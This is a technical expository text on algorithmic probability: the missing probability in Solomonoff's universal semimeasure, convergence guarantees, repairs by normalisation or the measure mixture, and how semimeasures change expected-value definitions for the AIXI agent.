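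Since the sum is finite, its terms go to zero, so M's predictions converge to μ's with μ-probability one. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the bound is about 69 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of steps at which M's probability for some symbol differs from μ's by more than 0.1 is at most 6,931. Leike and Hutter report that if a forecaster who knows μ expects to make E wrong guesses, a forecaster using M expects to make at most E plus a number on the order of √E.

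M can be a semimeasure because the proof uses only its dominance, but μ must be a measure. If μ gave each bit only 1/4 while M gave each 1/2, the relative entropy would be ½ ln ½, about −0.35, and negative terms like this could cancel errors elsewhere in the sum. Counting "no symbol" as an outcome would help only if the probability missing from M also dominated the probability missing from μ. Milovanov mentions that the definition of a universal semimeasure can include such a requirement, but the theorem holds without it. Sterkenburg also finds it unclear what convergence to a semimeasure would mean, since the data might stop arriving.

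### A limit on the total loss

The extra outcome also gives a bound on the missing probability itself. Let g be the conditional loss of M after data x. We merge all the actual symbols into one outcome, "some symbol", to which μ gives probability 1 and M gives 1 − g. Merging outcomes never increases relative entropy, so

d(x) ≥ −ln(1 − g) ≥ g

The expected sum of d over all steps is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, so the same bound holds for the expected sum of the conditional losses. If K(μ) = 100 bits, the bound is again about 69 plus the constant. Losing half the probability at a step adds ln 2, or one bit, to this sum. Apart from the constant, M can therefore be expected to lose half the probability at most 100 times in the whole infinite sequence.

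The expected loss could be small even if a few rare sequences had enormous losses. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that such losses are very improbable. It measures error at each step by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If we include "no symbol" among the outcomes, it contributes g to the distance. The paper's argument then shows that the total conditional loss exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). In the 100-bit example, the probability that the loss exceeds ln(1/w) by more than 20 is less than 1 in 22,000.

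The effect of the missing probability on a forecaster depends on the task. If the task is only to name the more likely symbol, the missing probability has no effect at that step, because multiplying both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change which is larger. Hutter makes the same point about any choice that minimises the expected loss for the next symbol. The missing probability worsens the forecaster's score when the score depends on the probabilities themselves, as log loss does.

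### When the losses occur

A finite total loss limits how many large losses can occur, but not when they occur. For example, a very short program generates the sequence of all 1s, so M's total loss on it is small.

The bound of Wood and colleagues implies that the conditional loss after n ones is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Most numbers just below a million take about 20 bits to specify, plus a few more to specify how many bits there are. The number 2^20 = 1,048,576 needs only a few bits to specify 20, plus a fixed instruction to raise 2 to that power. So the lower bound is roughly a million times higher at n = 2^20 than at a typical n nearby, up to a constant factor.

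The total loss can be finite despite these jumps. No shortest program is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n is at most 1. The loss at length 2^k is at least a constant divided by k². But the losses at the 2^(k−1) lengths between 2^(k−1) and 2^k are part of a finite total, so they average at most a constant divided by 2^(k−1). Losses at simple lengths also go to zero, but more slowly than the average loss at nearby lengths.

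We therefore can't guarantee any computable rate of decline. Suppose a computable function f(n) went to zero and always exceeded the conditional loss after n symbols. For each k, a program could search for a length at which f is below 2^(−k). The program needs only about 2 log₂ k bits to specify k, plus a fixed number of instructions, so the length it finds has a short description. M's loss at that length is therefore at least a constant divided by k², which exceeds 2^(−k), and therefore f, once k is large. This contradicts the assumption. The argument applies to every sequence because the bound of Wood and colleagues depends only on length.

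Losses can even jump at lengths that have no short description. Take a program that runs all programs of at most k bits in parallel and prints a 1 whenever one of them halts. It prints N ones, where N is the number of these programs that halt, and then keeps running without printing anything more. Specifying k takes about 2 log₂ k bits, so the loss after N ones is at least a constant divided by k². But describing N takes about k bits, because a much shorter description would let a program of fewer than k bits work out which of these programs halt and then print a string that none of them prints.

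For the sequence of all 1s, Hutter and Muchnik give M's probability of a 0 after n ones as 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. At the length N this is roughly 2^(−k), far less than the loss. At such lengths, almost all of the probability that M does not assign to the next 1 is therefore missing rather than assigned to the 0.

Hutter (2009) conjectured in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the poor predictions at simple lengths would survive normalisation, so that the effect is "not a semimeasure artifact, but 'real'". The result for constant sequences already confirms this for the sequence of all 1s. At length 2^20, M's probability that the next bit is 0 is of the same order as the lower bound on the loss, and rescaling the two next-bit probabilities to sum to one can only increase that probability. By contrast, the jumps at lengths like N come only from the missing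 probability, so normalisation would remove them.

With μ-probability one, the sum of the remaining conditional losses also goes to zero, because the total is finite. An agent that interpreted the conditional loss as its chance of dying would therefore see that chance decline over time, though with the same irregular jumps.

Without the assumption that a computable measure generates the data, the loss need not decline. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane build a sequence from blocks so that, after the nth block, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to at most a constant times 2^(−n), and so the conditional loss comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often. They use this sequence to show that M can fail to learn predictable bits within an otherwise incomputable sequence.

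### Failure on individual random sequences

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as the set of exceptions has probability zero. Under a fair coin, every individual sequence has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that M succeeds on any particular sequence. One might naturally hope that M succeeds on all sequences that look like typical output of μ.

Martin-Löf randomness makes "typical" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ, or algorithmically random, if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every prefix x of the sequence. This means that no computer program explains the data better than μ by more than a constant factor. The sequence 010101… is not random for a fair coin, because M stays above a positive constant on its prefixes while the coin's probability halves at every step. A random sequence passes every algorithmic test for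 regularities, and a sequence drawn from μ is random with probability one.

Hutter and Muchnik proved that the hope fails for some universal semimeasures. Milovanov's short version of the construction uses Chaitin's number α, the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. The binary digits of α form a random sequence for a fair coin, yet an algorithm can approximate α from below by waiting for programs to halt. Each infinite binary sequence represents a number between 0 and 1. Let Q(x) be the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that begins with x and represents a number smaller than α. Q is lower semicomputable because α can be approximated from below.

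Suppose α begins 0.10 in binary and we have seen the first digit, 1. Every number that begins with 1 and is smaller than α must have 0 as its second digit, since 0.11 is already too large. Q therefore predicts a 0 with certainty, although the coin has probability 1/2 of producing one. The same happens at each of the infinitely many later 0s in α.

Q is not universal, but a mixture of Q and M is. Hutter and Muchnik mix a semimeasure of the same kind as Q, built from a slightly different random sequence, with a universal semimeasure, using weights of 8/9 and 1/9. At a fixed fraction of all steps, the mixture gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. More data doesn't correct the error, because on a random sequence the universal part can exceed the coin's probability by at most a constant factor, so it never outweighs the misleading part.

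The failure comes from admitting Q as a hypothesis and giving it a large weight, not from missing probability. Q(x0) + Q(x1) equals Q(x) at every string, so Q's only defect is that its total is α instead of 1. Discarding the programs that stop would leave Q in the mixture, and rescaling the predictions could only raise the 2/3. Semimeasures matter only indirectly, because if Q's total were exactly 1, subtraction would turn the approximation from below into a full computation, and Q could not follow an incomputable number.

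In Hutter and Muchnik's second proof, an arbitrarily small weight on a misleading semimeasure is enough to cause a failure. That semimeasure does lose probability along the sequence, and the proof shows only that at least one of two universal semimeasures fails, not which. So missing probability may contribute to such failures, but they can occur without it. Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal semimeasure fails on some random sequence. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reports that Lattimore and Hutter later showed that convergence on all random sequences does not hold in general.

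Restricting the mixture restores convergence. Hutter and Muchnik keep a lower semicomputable semimeasure's values on strings of length n only if they add up to more than 1 − 1/n. A probability measure passes this test at every length. Any other semimeasure eventually fails, and they set its values to zero from that length on. Q fails at the first n for which α is not above 1 − 1/n. The resulting mixture, W, is still lower semicomputable and still dominates every computable measure, and its predictions converge on every random sequence. W also loses probability whenever one of its components drops to zero, which is further evidence that lost probability does not cause the failure to converge. However, W does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and Hutter and Muchnik could not prove how fast it converges on individual random sequences.

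Milovanov predicts with a single computable measure instead of a mixture. After data x, he chooses the measure P that minimises 3K(P) − log₂ P(x), which balances the measure's complexity against its fit to the data. No probability is missing, because P is a measure. On a random sequence, he can only ever choose finitely many measures, and he eventually stops choosing those for which the sequence is not random. By a theorem that Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987, the predictions of the remaining measures converge to one another, so switching between them does not harm the predictions in the long run.

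Milovanov's bound on the expected total of squared errors is of the order of K(μ) · 2^(1.5 K(μ)). When K(μ) is 100 bits, this is about 10^47, compared with 69 for M. He knows of no case in which the errors come anywhere near this bound, and suggests that a much better one may exist. For now, a forecaster who wants convergence on every random sequence has to accept a far weaker guarantee about speed, or none. M's failures to converge have probability zero if the data come from a computable measure.

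## Repairing the prior by normalisation or by discarding programs that stop

Solomonoff's method turns M into a probability measure by rescaling its next-symbol probabilities at every step so that they sum to one. Another method removes all the programs that stop and rescales what is left. Both resulting measures dominate every computable probability measure, but they make different predictions, and the second is much harder to approximate.

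### Two repairs

Solomonoff normalisation gives the empty string the value 1 and works out the values of longer strings one symbol at a time. If N is normalised M, then

N(ε) = 1

N(xa) = N(x) · M(xa) / Σ M(xb), summing over all symbols b

To predict the symbol after x, we therefore divide M(xa) by the sum of M's values on the one-symbol extensions of x instead of by M(x). If M assigns probability 0.6 to a 0 and 0.2 to a 1, N assigns them 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the ratio at three to one. No other probability measure preserves this ratio at every string, because the two probabilities must sum to one and their ratio then determines both.

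The second method uses the measure mixture, which Leike and Hutter take from a 1983 paper by Péter Gács:

M∞(x) = lim Σ M(xy), summing over all strings y of length n, as n goes to infinity

For a fixed n, the sum is the probability that the universal machine, running on coin flips, prints x and then at least n more symbols. A program that prints x, then k more symbols, and then stops contributes to the sum only while n is at most k. In the limit, only programs that print forever remain. The measure mixture is additive, but its value at the empty string is the probability that the machine's output is infinite, which is less than one. Dividing every value by this constant gives a probability measure, the normalised measure mixture.

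We can apply both repairs to a mixture of three programs, each with weight 1/3, in which A prints 1s forever, B prints 010101… and C prints 11 and then loops. All three programs print a first symbol, so no probability is missing at that step, and Solomonoff normalisation leaves the probability of a 1 at 2/3. After 11, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 1/2, which normalisation raises to 1. The measure mixture leaves out C, so its values at 0 and 1 are both 1/3, and dividing by their total of 2/3 gives each first symbol a probability of 1/2.

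| | Original mixture | Solomonoff normalisation | Normalised measure mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol is 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Another 1 after 11 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole sequence is 1111… | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Whole sequence is 0101… | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Solomonoff normalisation uses a program's predictions until the program stops, and then divides its weight among the programs that have printed the same symbols and continue printing. Here all of C's weight goes to A. The measure mixture never uses the predictions of a program that will eventually stop.

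The two repairs condition on different events. Normalised M gives the probability that a comes next, given that the machine has printed x and will print at least one more symbol. The normalised measure mixture gives the probability that a comes next, given that the machine has printed x and will go on printing forever. If we are certain from the start that the data will never end, and we treat the machine's output as a model of the data, Bayes' rule gives the second probability.

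In principle, we could sample from either distribution by running the universal machine repeatedly on fresh coin flips. For the normalised measure mixture, we would keep the first run with infinite output. For normalised M, we would build the sequence one symbol at a time, repeating the run until the machine printed the sequence so far, x, followed by at least one more symbol, and then adding the first symbol after x to the sequence. Neither procedure works in practice, because a run can go on forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can decide when to give up on it.

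Both repairs satisfy additivity, but so do much stranger ones. For example, after 11 we could assign the missing 1/2 to a 0, and the result would still be a probability measure, even though neither A nor C ever prints a 0 there.

### How well an algorithm can approximate them

Leike and Hutter worked out how hard it is to approximate each prior's value at a string and, separately, its next-symbol probabilities.

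| Prior | Value at a string | Next-symbol probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| Normalised M | limit computable | limit computable |
| Measure mixture | approximable from above with a halting oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |
| Normalised measure mixture | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

M(x) is lower semicomputable, meaning that we can approximate it by computable estimates that only rise. Normalised M necessarily loses this property, since no prior can combine additivity, dominance and lower semicomputability. But a forecaster uses the next-symbol probabilities, and those of M are already no better than limit computable, so normalisation makes prediction no less computable. We approximate M(x0) and M(x1) from below, as before, and divide each estimate by the sum of the two.

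If we stop too early, both estimates may still be zero, as they were when we interrupted program A before its third 1. There is then nothing to rescale, so Hutter gives every symbol the same probability and describes this choice as arbitrary.

The measure mixture is harder to compute because it involves one limit inside another. For each n, we have to find the probability that the machine prints x and at least n more symbols, which we can only approximate from below, and then we have to let n grow. With a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any given program halts, we could compute each of these probabilities as accurately as we liked. They fall as n grows, so they would approach M∞(x) from above. The next-symbol probabilities are quotients of two values of M∞, so their estimates could rise or fall even with the oracle.

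Leike and Hutter design a universal machine for which no algorithm without an oracle can produce estimates that converge to the measure mixture M∞. Their proof encodes a question that no limit computable function can answer, such as whether the nth program halts on every input. Given n + 1 ones followed by a 0, the machine prints those same symbols. It then runs the nth program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and prints another 0 each time the program halts. The output is infinite, and adds 2^(−n−2) to the measure mixture, exactly when the nth program halts on every input.

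The rest of the machine is symmetric: whenever it prints something on one of its other inputs, it prints the same thing with the 0s and 1s swapped on another input of the same length. These inputs therefore contribute equally to M∞ at the string of n + 1 ones followed by a 0 and at the string of n + 1 zeros followed by a 1. The two values of M∞ differ by 2^(−n−2) if the nth program halts on every input, and are equal otherwise. Estimates that converged to M∞ would eventually settle, for every n, whether the nth program halts on every input, which is impossible.

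Leike and Hutter prove this only for this specially built machine, not for every universal machine. They require an ideal to be at least limit computable. The measure mixture is not limit computable on such a machine, whereas M and normalised M are on every machine.

### What happens to the prediction guarantee

Solomonoff normalisation never lowers a value. At each step, it divides M's next-symbol probabilities by 1 − g, where g is the conditional loss, so

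N(x) = M(x) · Π 1/(1 − g), multiplying over all prefixes of x shorter than x itself

Every factor is at least 1, so N(x) is at least M(x), and N dominates everything that M dominates. Hutter concludes that Solomonoff's bound on the expected squared errors also holds for N. N's log loss is at most M's on every sequence. The difference is the sum of −ln(1 − g) over all steps, which is finite with probability one if a computable measure generates the data.

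Normalisation doesn't always improve an individual prediction. Suppose the true probabilities of 0 and 1 are 1/2 each. If M gives each of them 1/4, normalisation removes the whole error. But if M gives them 0.5 and 0.1, normalisation raises the sum of squared errors from 0.16 to about 0.22, because it increases the probability of a 0, which was already right. Hutter notes that normalisation may therefore make convergence faster or slower.

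Requiring dominance narrows the choice of repair no more than requiring additivity did. Any rule that distributes the missing probability among the next symbols only adds to M's predictions, so the resulting measure never assigns a string less probability than M does. Even the rule that always gives the missing probability to 0 produces a measure with Solomonoff's guarantee.

The measure mixture M∞ takes probability away from M, but it still dominates every computable probability measure μ. For some constant c > 0, M(xy) is at least c · μ(xy). If we sum over all strings y of length n, the right-hand side becomes c · μ(x), because the probabilities μ gives to the extensions of x add up to μ(x). This holds for every n, so M∞(x) is at least c · μ(x). Normalising divides M∞ by a constant below one, which can only raise its values. The normalised measure mixture therefore has Solomonoff's guarantee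 too, and all these repairs eventually agree if the data come from a computable measure.

### Learning a pattern in some of the bits

The repairs matter more when only part of the data follows a computable rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* starts from a sequence in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd bits are arbitrary. If no computable measure generates the odd bits, Solomonoff's theorem doesn't apply to the sequence, yet a child would soon learn to predict the even ones. Online classification has the same structure. A program is given a series of images of written characters, and it guesses each character and is then given the answer before the next image. A simple rule may connect images to characters even if no computable distribution generates the images.

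In the general result, f is a computable function that takes the data so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on some sequence and all of them are correct, then at the steps where f makes a prediction, normalised M's probability for the correct bit converges to one. The other bits can be arbitrary.

The proof shows that the programs which disagree with f have little weight. Let x be the data before a step at which f correctly predicts the bit b, and let b′ be the other bit. We run the universal machine and cut off each program's output just after the first bit that differs from f's prediction. Since f makes no mistakes on x, a program whose output begins with xb′ now prints exactly xb′. An algorithm can make this cut and then halt, so the total weight of these programs, M(xb′), is at most a constant times m(xb′), where m is the discrete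 prior, the probability that a universal machine prints exactly a given string and halts.

The values m(xb′) and m(xb) are equal up to a constant factor, because a short instruction to flip the last bit turns a program for one string into a program for the other. So

M(xb′) / M(xb) ≤ constant · m(xb) / M(xb)

Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved, in a result unpublished at the time, that the ratio of m to M goes to zero along every infinite sequence. Normalised M's probability for the correct next bit therefore goes to one.

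This argument only relates the two bits' probabilities to each other, so it does not limit how much probability M loses. M's own probability for the correct bit need not converge to one. To show this, we first construct strings after which M loses almost all its probability. We pick a number n, start with the empty string as z and approximate M from below. Whenever the estimate for z0 or z1 rises above 2^(−n), we extend z by the other bit. Each extension excludes at least 2^(−n) of M's probability, so we extend z at most 2^n times. Once the extensions end, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n).

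But M(z) is fairly large. A program can carry out this construction given only n, printing each bit of z as it finds it, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). For n = 100, K(n) is around 13 bits plus a constant, so M assigns 0 and 1 a combined probability of at most about 2^(−86) after z, up to a constant factor. The program that printed z never prints another bit, because it waits for an estimate to cross the threshold and none does.

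Joining such strings together gives the earlier sequence, on which M's conditional loss comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often. We write every bit of this sequence twice, so that each second copy is predictable. Any program that prints a beginning of the original sequence and then stops can be converted into one that prints the first copy of each bit immediately but waits until the original program produces the next bit before printing the second copy. The new program therefore stops just before a predictable copy. As a result, M loses at least a fixed fraction of its probability at infinitely many predictable bits, and its probability for the correct bit is below one by at least that fraction each time.

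This failure comes entirely from missing probability. Normalised M gives every bit at least as much probability as M does, so M's probability for the wrong copy also goes to zero. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* points out that M's probability for the correct copy always stays above some positive constant. A forecaster who only has to name the likelier bit does equally well with either prior. But M's log loss increases by at least a fixed amount each time its probability for the correct bit drops, so the total on the predictable bits grows without limit. The 2011 paper leaves open whether the corresponding errors of normalised M have a finite sum. Leike and Hutter later used the same sequence in the first proof that M's next-symbol probabilities are not lower semicomputable.

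The positive theorem requires f to announce when it abstains. If f could instead run forever when it had no prediction, an algorithm could not always find f's first mistake, and the proof would fail. Such an f could predict the 1s in a sequence that records which programs halt, by running each program and predicting a 1 if it halted. It would never answer for the others. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* conjectures that the theorem is false for functions of this kind.

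A second version of the theorem allows f to run forever on data that never occur. For example, suppose a sequence consists of programs, each followed by the first bit that it prints. To predict that bit, f runs the program. It would run forever on a program that prints nothing, but the sequence contains no such programs, so normalised M learns the pattern. The 2011 paper leaves open what happens if the pattern involves chance.

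The measure mixture M∞ can also be far smaller than M on the strings z. Any infinite output that begins with z also begins with z0 or z1, so M∞(z) is at most M(z0) + M(z1), which can be a tiny fraction of M(z). The measure mixture therefore doesn't dominate M, and the proof for normalised M doesn't carry over to it directly.

### The case for and against normalisation

In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2008) acknowledges that other normalisations are possible but argues that his is the best. He claims that it makes the ratio of the normalised value to M(x) as large as possible for every x. A larger ratio gives a smaller bound on the expected squared error, so he expects the normalised predictions to converge faster.

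Taken literally, this can't be true of any normalisation. A probability measure's values at all strings of a given length add up to one, so if one measure is higher than another at some string, it must be lower at another string of the same length. In the mixture of three programs, Solomonoff normalisation multiplies the probability of the all-1s sequence by 2, while the normalised measure mixture multiplies it by 3/2. For B's sequence, the factors are 1 and 3/2. If A generates the data, the total log loss in nats is 0.41 under Solomonoff normalisation and 0.69 under the measure mixture. If B does, the losses are 1.10 and 0.69. A weaker claim holds for a single step. Of all the ways to divide N(x) between x0 and x1, Solomonoff's makes the smaller of the ratios N(x0)/M(x0) and N(x1)/M(x1) as large as possible.

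Normalisation also has the awkward feature that a program that loops can affect the relative probabilities of other programs' sequences. In the example, A and B start with equal weights, but A's sequence ends up twice as probable as B's because C happened to print 11 before it looped. If C had printed 01 instead, B's sequence would have been more probable, although neither A nor B would have changed. Under the normalised measure mixture, both sequences have probability 1/2 in either case. One can defend the effect by treating C as a predictor that was right for two symbols and then stopped making predictions, so that its weight remains available for others, but this means no longer treating C as a complete account of where the data come from.

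Normalised M also lacks such an account. The universal machine, run on coin flips, generates data with M's probabilities, but no monotone machine does this for normalised M, because normalised M isn't lower semicomputable. It is a rule for making predictions and doesn't describe the behaviour of any program in the class.

Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't mix all the limit computable measures if we are willing to accept a prior that is only limit computable. One answer is that the mixture wouldn't be limit computable, since the diagonal proof applies to this class too. Normalised M is limit computable and still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. But unlike M, it doesn't dominate the whole class to which it belongs, the limit computable measures.

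Campbell (2013), in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues that we should keep the missing probability. He imagines that a black box has fallen to Earth and is stamping 0s and 1s on a tape. As far as we know, the box may next print a 0, print a 1, or never print anything again. M gives each outcome a probability, and the missing probability is the probability that the box never prints again. Normalisation sets this probability to zero. If the box can stop, normalised M therefore can't dominate the true process once we count stopping as an outcome, and Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee that its predictions will be accurate.

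Campbell accepts a method with only two outcomes if we can dismiss the possibility that the box will stop, for example because someone trustworthy has looked inside. His objection is therefore decisive for data that may end, but it has little force in the usual setting of universal induction, which assumes that the data never end. There, the selected-bits theorem is a better argument for normalisation than Solomonoff's own, because it identifies something that normalised M learns and M may not. Even so, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* reports that most researchers have kept the unnormalised M for technical convenience, since the difference seldom affects their results. It calls Solomonoff's normalisation "philosophically and technically the most attractive", but notes that it isn't unique.

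### Mixing only a list of measures

We can also avoid missing probability by leaving semimeasures out of the mixture. We choose a list of computable probability measures that an algorithm can generate, and mix them with weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The list might contain every coin with a rational probability of heads, every repeating sequence, and every rule that uses the last few symbols to set rational probabilities for the next one. The mixture is additive and computable.

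If the data come from a measure on the list, the predictions of such a mixture converge to that measure's with probability one. Sterkenburg derives this from a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. M has the same kind of guarantee for all computable measures.

The mixture isn't universal, however, because the diagonal construction produces a computable sequence that the mixture never learns. Adding that sequence to the mixture doesn't make it universal, because the construction then produces another sequence that the enlarged mixture fails to learn, and so on.

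According to Sterkenburg, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm rests on restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. With a restricted mixture, the assumptions are explicit in the list. To choose a good list, we need to know something about the data in advance, and a universal prior was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

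## How expected value changes when probabilities do not sum to one

Unlike a forecaster, an agent has to choose actions, which requires comparing expected values. An expected value is the sum of each payoff times its probability, so its meaning is clear only if the probabilities cover every outcome. If a history can stop after the agent has received some reward, we have to decide whether that reward counts. The two definitions in the literature treat such rewards differently and can lead the agent to choose opposite actions.

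### Agents, environments and AIXI

At each time step t, an agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. A robot might move a motor, receive a camera image and get a reward of 1 from its supervisor. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history.

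An environment ν gives the probability of the percepts when we supply the actions. We write this as ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t), where the double bar shows that ν assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves. The probability of the first t percepts may depend on the first t actions but not on later ones. For any fixed sequence of actions, ν is a semimeasure over percepts:

Σ ν(e₁…e_t e ‖ a₁…a_t a) ≤ ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t), summing over all percepts e

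The gap between the two sides is the probability lost when the agent takes action a. This gap can differ between actions, so an agent can influence how much probability is lost.

The universal mixture ξ is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two ways to build it. One is to weight each environment ν by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν's position in a list of all environments. The other is to feed a universal monotone machine coin flips and the agent's actions, and take the probability that it prints the percepts. Like M, ξ is lower semicomputable and its probabilities sum to less than one, because some programs read an action and never print another percept.

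Rewards over an infinite future can add up to infinity, so the agent multiplies the reward at step t by a non-negative discount γ_t, where the discounts have a finite sum. We write Γ_t for the sum of the discounts from step t onwards, and divide the discounted sum of rewards from step t by Γ_t so that values stay between 0 and 1 when rewards do. With γ_t = 2^(−t), for example, Γ₁ is 1, and each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. An agent with a fixed lifetime m gives every step up to m the discount 1 and every later step the discount 0.

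AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the agent that maximises expected discounted reward under ξ. This description is incomplete because ξ is not a probability measure for every sequence of actions.

### Two definitions of value

Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses the iterative value. At the start of the history, the iterative value of a policy is

(1/Γ₁) · lim Σ ν(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) · (γ₁r₁ + … + γ_m r_m), as m goes to infinity

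The policy determines the actions. For each sequence of m percepts, we add up the discounted rewards and multiply the total by the sequence's probability. We then sum the results over all sequences of that length and let m grow. Leike and Hutter explain that this is the natural way to adapt game-tree search, as in chess, to an environment that involves chance.

They propose the recursive value instead for infinite horizons:

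(1/Γ₁) · Σ Σ ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) · γ_t r_t

Here the outer sum runs over all time steps t and the inner sum over all percept sequences of length t. Each reward is multiplied by the probability of receiving it, whatever happens afterwards. To find either value later in the history, we start the sums at the present step, use probabilities conditional on the percepts so far, and divide by Γ_t instead of Γ₁. (The 2015 paper writes V for the iterative value and W for the recursive value, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, swaps the letters.)

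To compare the definitions, we can follow a single reward, r_k. In the iterative sum with m steps, r_k appears once for every way in which the history can continue from step k to step m. Its total weight is therefore

γ_k · Σ ν(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m), summing over all continuations e_(k+1)…e_m

If ν is a probability measure, summing over the last percept e_m gives the probability of the first m − 1 percepts. Summing over e_(m−1) gives the probability of the first m − 2, and so on, until we reach ν(e₁…e_k ‖ a₁…a_k). This is the weight of r_k in the recursive sum for every k, so the two values agree.

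If ν is a semimeasure, each of these steps can lose probability. The remaining probability is the probability that the history begins with e₁…e_k and lasts at least m steps. As m grows, this falls towards the probability that the history begins with e₁…e_k and never ends. The recursive value therefore exceeds the iterative value by the expected discounted reward from histories that end, divided by Γ₁. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem gives a probability measure on finite and infinite sequences, which we can use to calculate this difference whether or not we believe the real history might end.

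### A reward followed by nothing

Leike and Hutter prove that an iterative agent can fail badly at maximising expected reward. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions at the first step. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the agent receives no more percepts. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the environment then continues forever with a reward of 0 at every step.

After α, the probability of receiving two or more percepts is zero. The iterative sum is γ₁ for m = 1 but zero for every larger m, so the limit is zero. After β, the history continues with certainty, and the sum is γ₁ε for every m. The iterative agent therefore chooses β.

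The recursive value of α is γ₁/Γ₁, because the agent is certain to receive the reward of 1. The recursive value of β is γ₁ε/Γ₁. With γ_t = 2^(−t) and ε = 0.01, the recursive values of α and β are 0.5 and 0.005, while the iterative values are 0 and 0.005. The iterative agent therefore chooses β and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had. This loss approaches 100% as ε approaches 0.

A fixed lifetime doesn't remove the problem. If the agent cares about only two steps, the iterative sum still runs over sequences of two percepts, and α never produces a second one. Yet neither action yields anything of value at the second step.

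### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which the agent can take a risk repeatedly. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that no percept arrives then or ever again. The discount is γ_t = 2^(−t).

An agent that always takes action 1 loses no probability, so both definitions give the same value:

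1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), since it must have been lucky t times. Its recursive value is therefore

Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The iterative value is the limit, as m grows, of the probability of receiving all m percepts, 2^(−m), times the total discounted reward in such a history, 2 · (1 − 2^(−m)). The probability goes to zero and the reward stays below 2, so the iterative value is 0.

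| Steps included (m) | Chance of m percepts | Iterative sum | Recursive sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.219 | 0.656 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0.002 | 0.667 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both definitions rank always taking action 1 above always taking action 2. Solomonoff normalisation reverses this ranking. It rescales the percept probabilities after each action so that they sum to one. This removes the risk of action 2 by making its reward of 2 certain, so always taking action 2 is worth 2.

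The iterative value isn't a conditional expectation in the usual sense, although Leike and Hutter say it "conditions on surviving forever". Suppose the agent takes action 2 once and action 1 from then on. If the first reward arrives, the history never ends, and the total discounted reward is 2 · 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. The iterative value multiplies this by the probability of survival, 1/2, which gives 3/4. A conditional expectation would divide by that probability again and give 3/2, which is more than the safe policy is worth. An agent that conditioned on survival would therefore ignore the risk of the history ending, whereas the iterative agent counts every ending as the loss of all rewards from the present step onwards, including those received before the ending.

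They also compare the iterative value with the measure mixture, which leaves out the programs that stop. The comparison is apt, but it is more complicated for an agent because whether a program stops may depend on later actions. Suppose the agent in the perilous environment begins with action 1. The probability that it receives the first reward and the history never ends is 1 if it keeps taking action 1, but 0 if it takes action 2 from then on. The part of ξ that continues forever is therefore not an environment in the sense defined above, because the probability it gives to the first percept depends on future actions.

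### Discounts that no longer discount

Discounting is supposed to make the distant future unimportant. Leike and Hutter state that, for the recursive value, if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values differ by at most Γ_(k+1)/Γ₁. With the discount 2^(−t), this bound is 2^(−k).

The iterative value has no such bound. Suppose an agent in the perilous environment takes action 1 for the first hundred steps and action 2 from then on. The recursive value of this policy is 1 − 2^(−100)/3, almost the same as that of the safe policy. Its iterative value is 0, because the history ends with probability one, which removes all the earlier rewards from the sum. Events after step 100 therefore determine whether the first hundred rewards count, even though those later events have almost no weight themselves.

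This can also make the agent's plans inconsistent. Change the perilous environment so that action 2 pays 4, with the same chance of 1/2 that no percept arrives. At the first step, some of the iterative values are

- always action 1: 1
- action 2 once, then action 1 forever: 1/2 · (4 · 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.25
- action 2 twice, then action 1 forever: 1/4 · (4 · 3/4 + 1/4) = 0.8125

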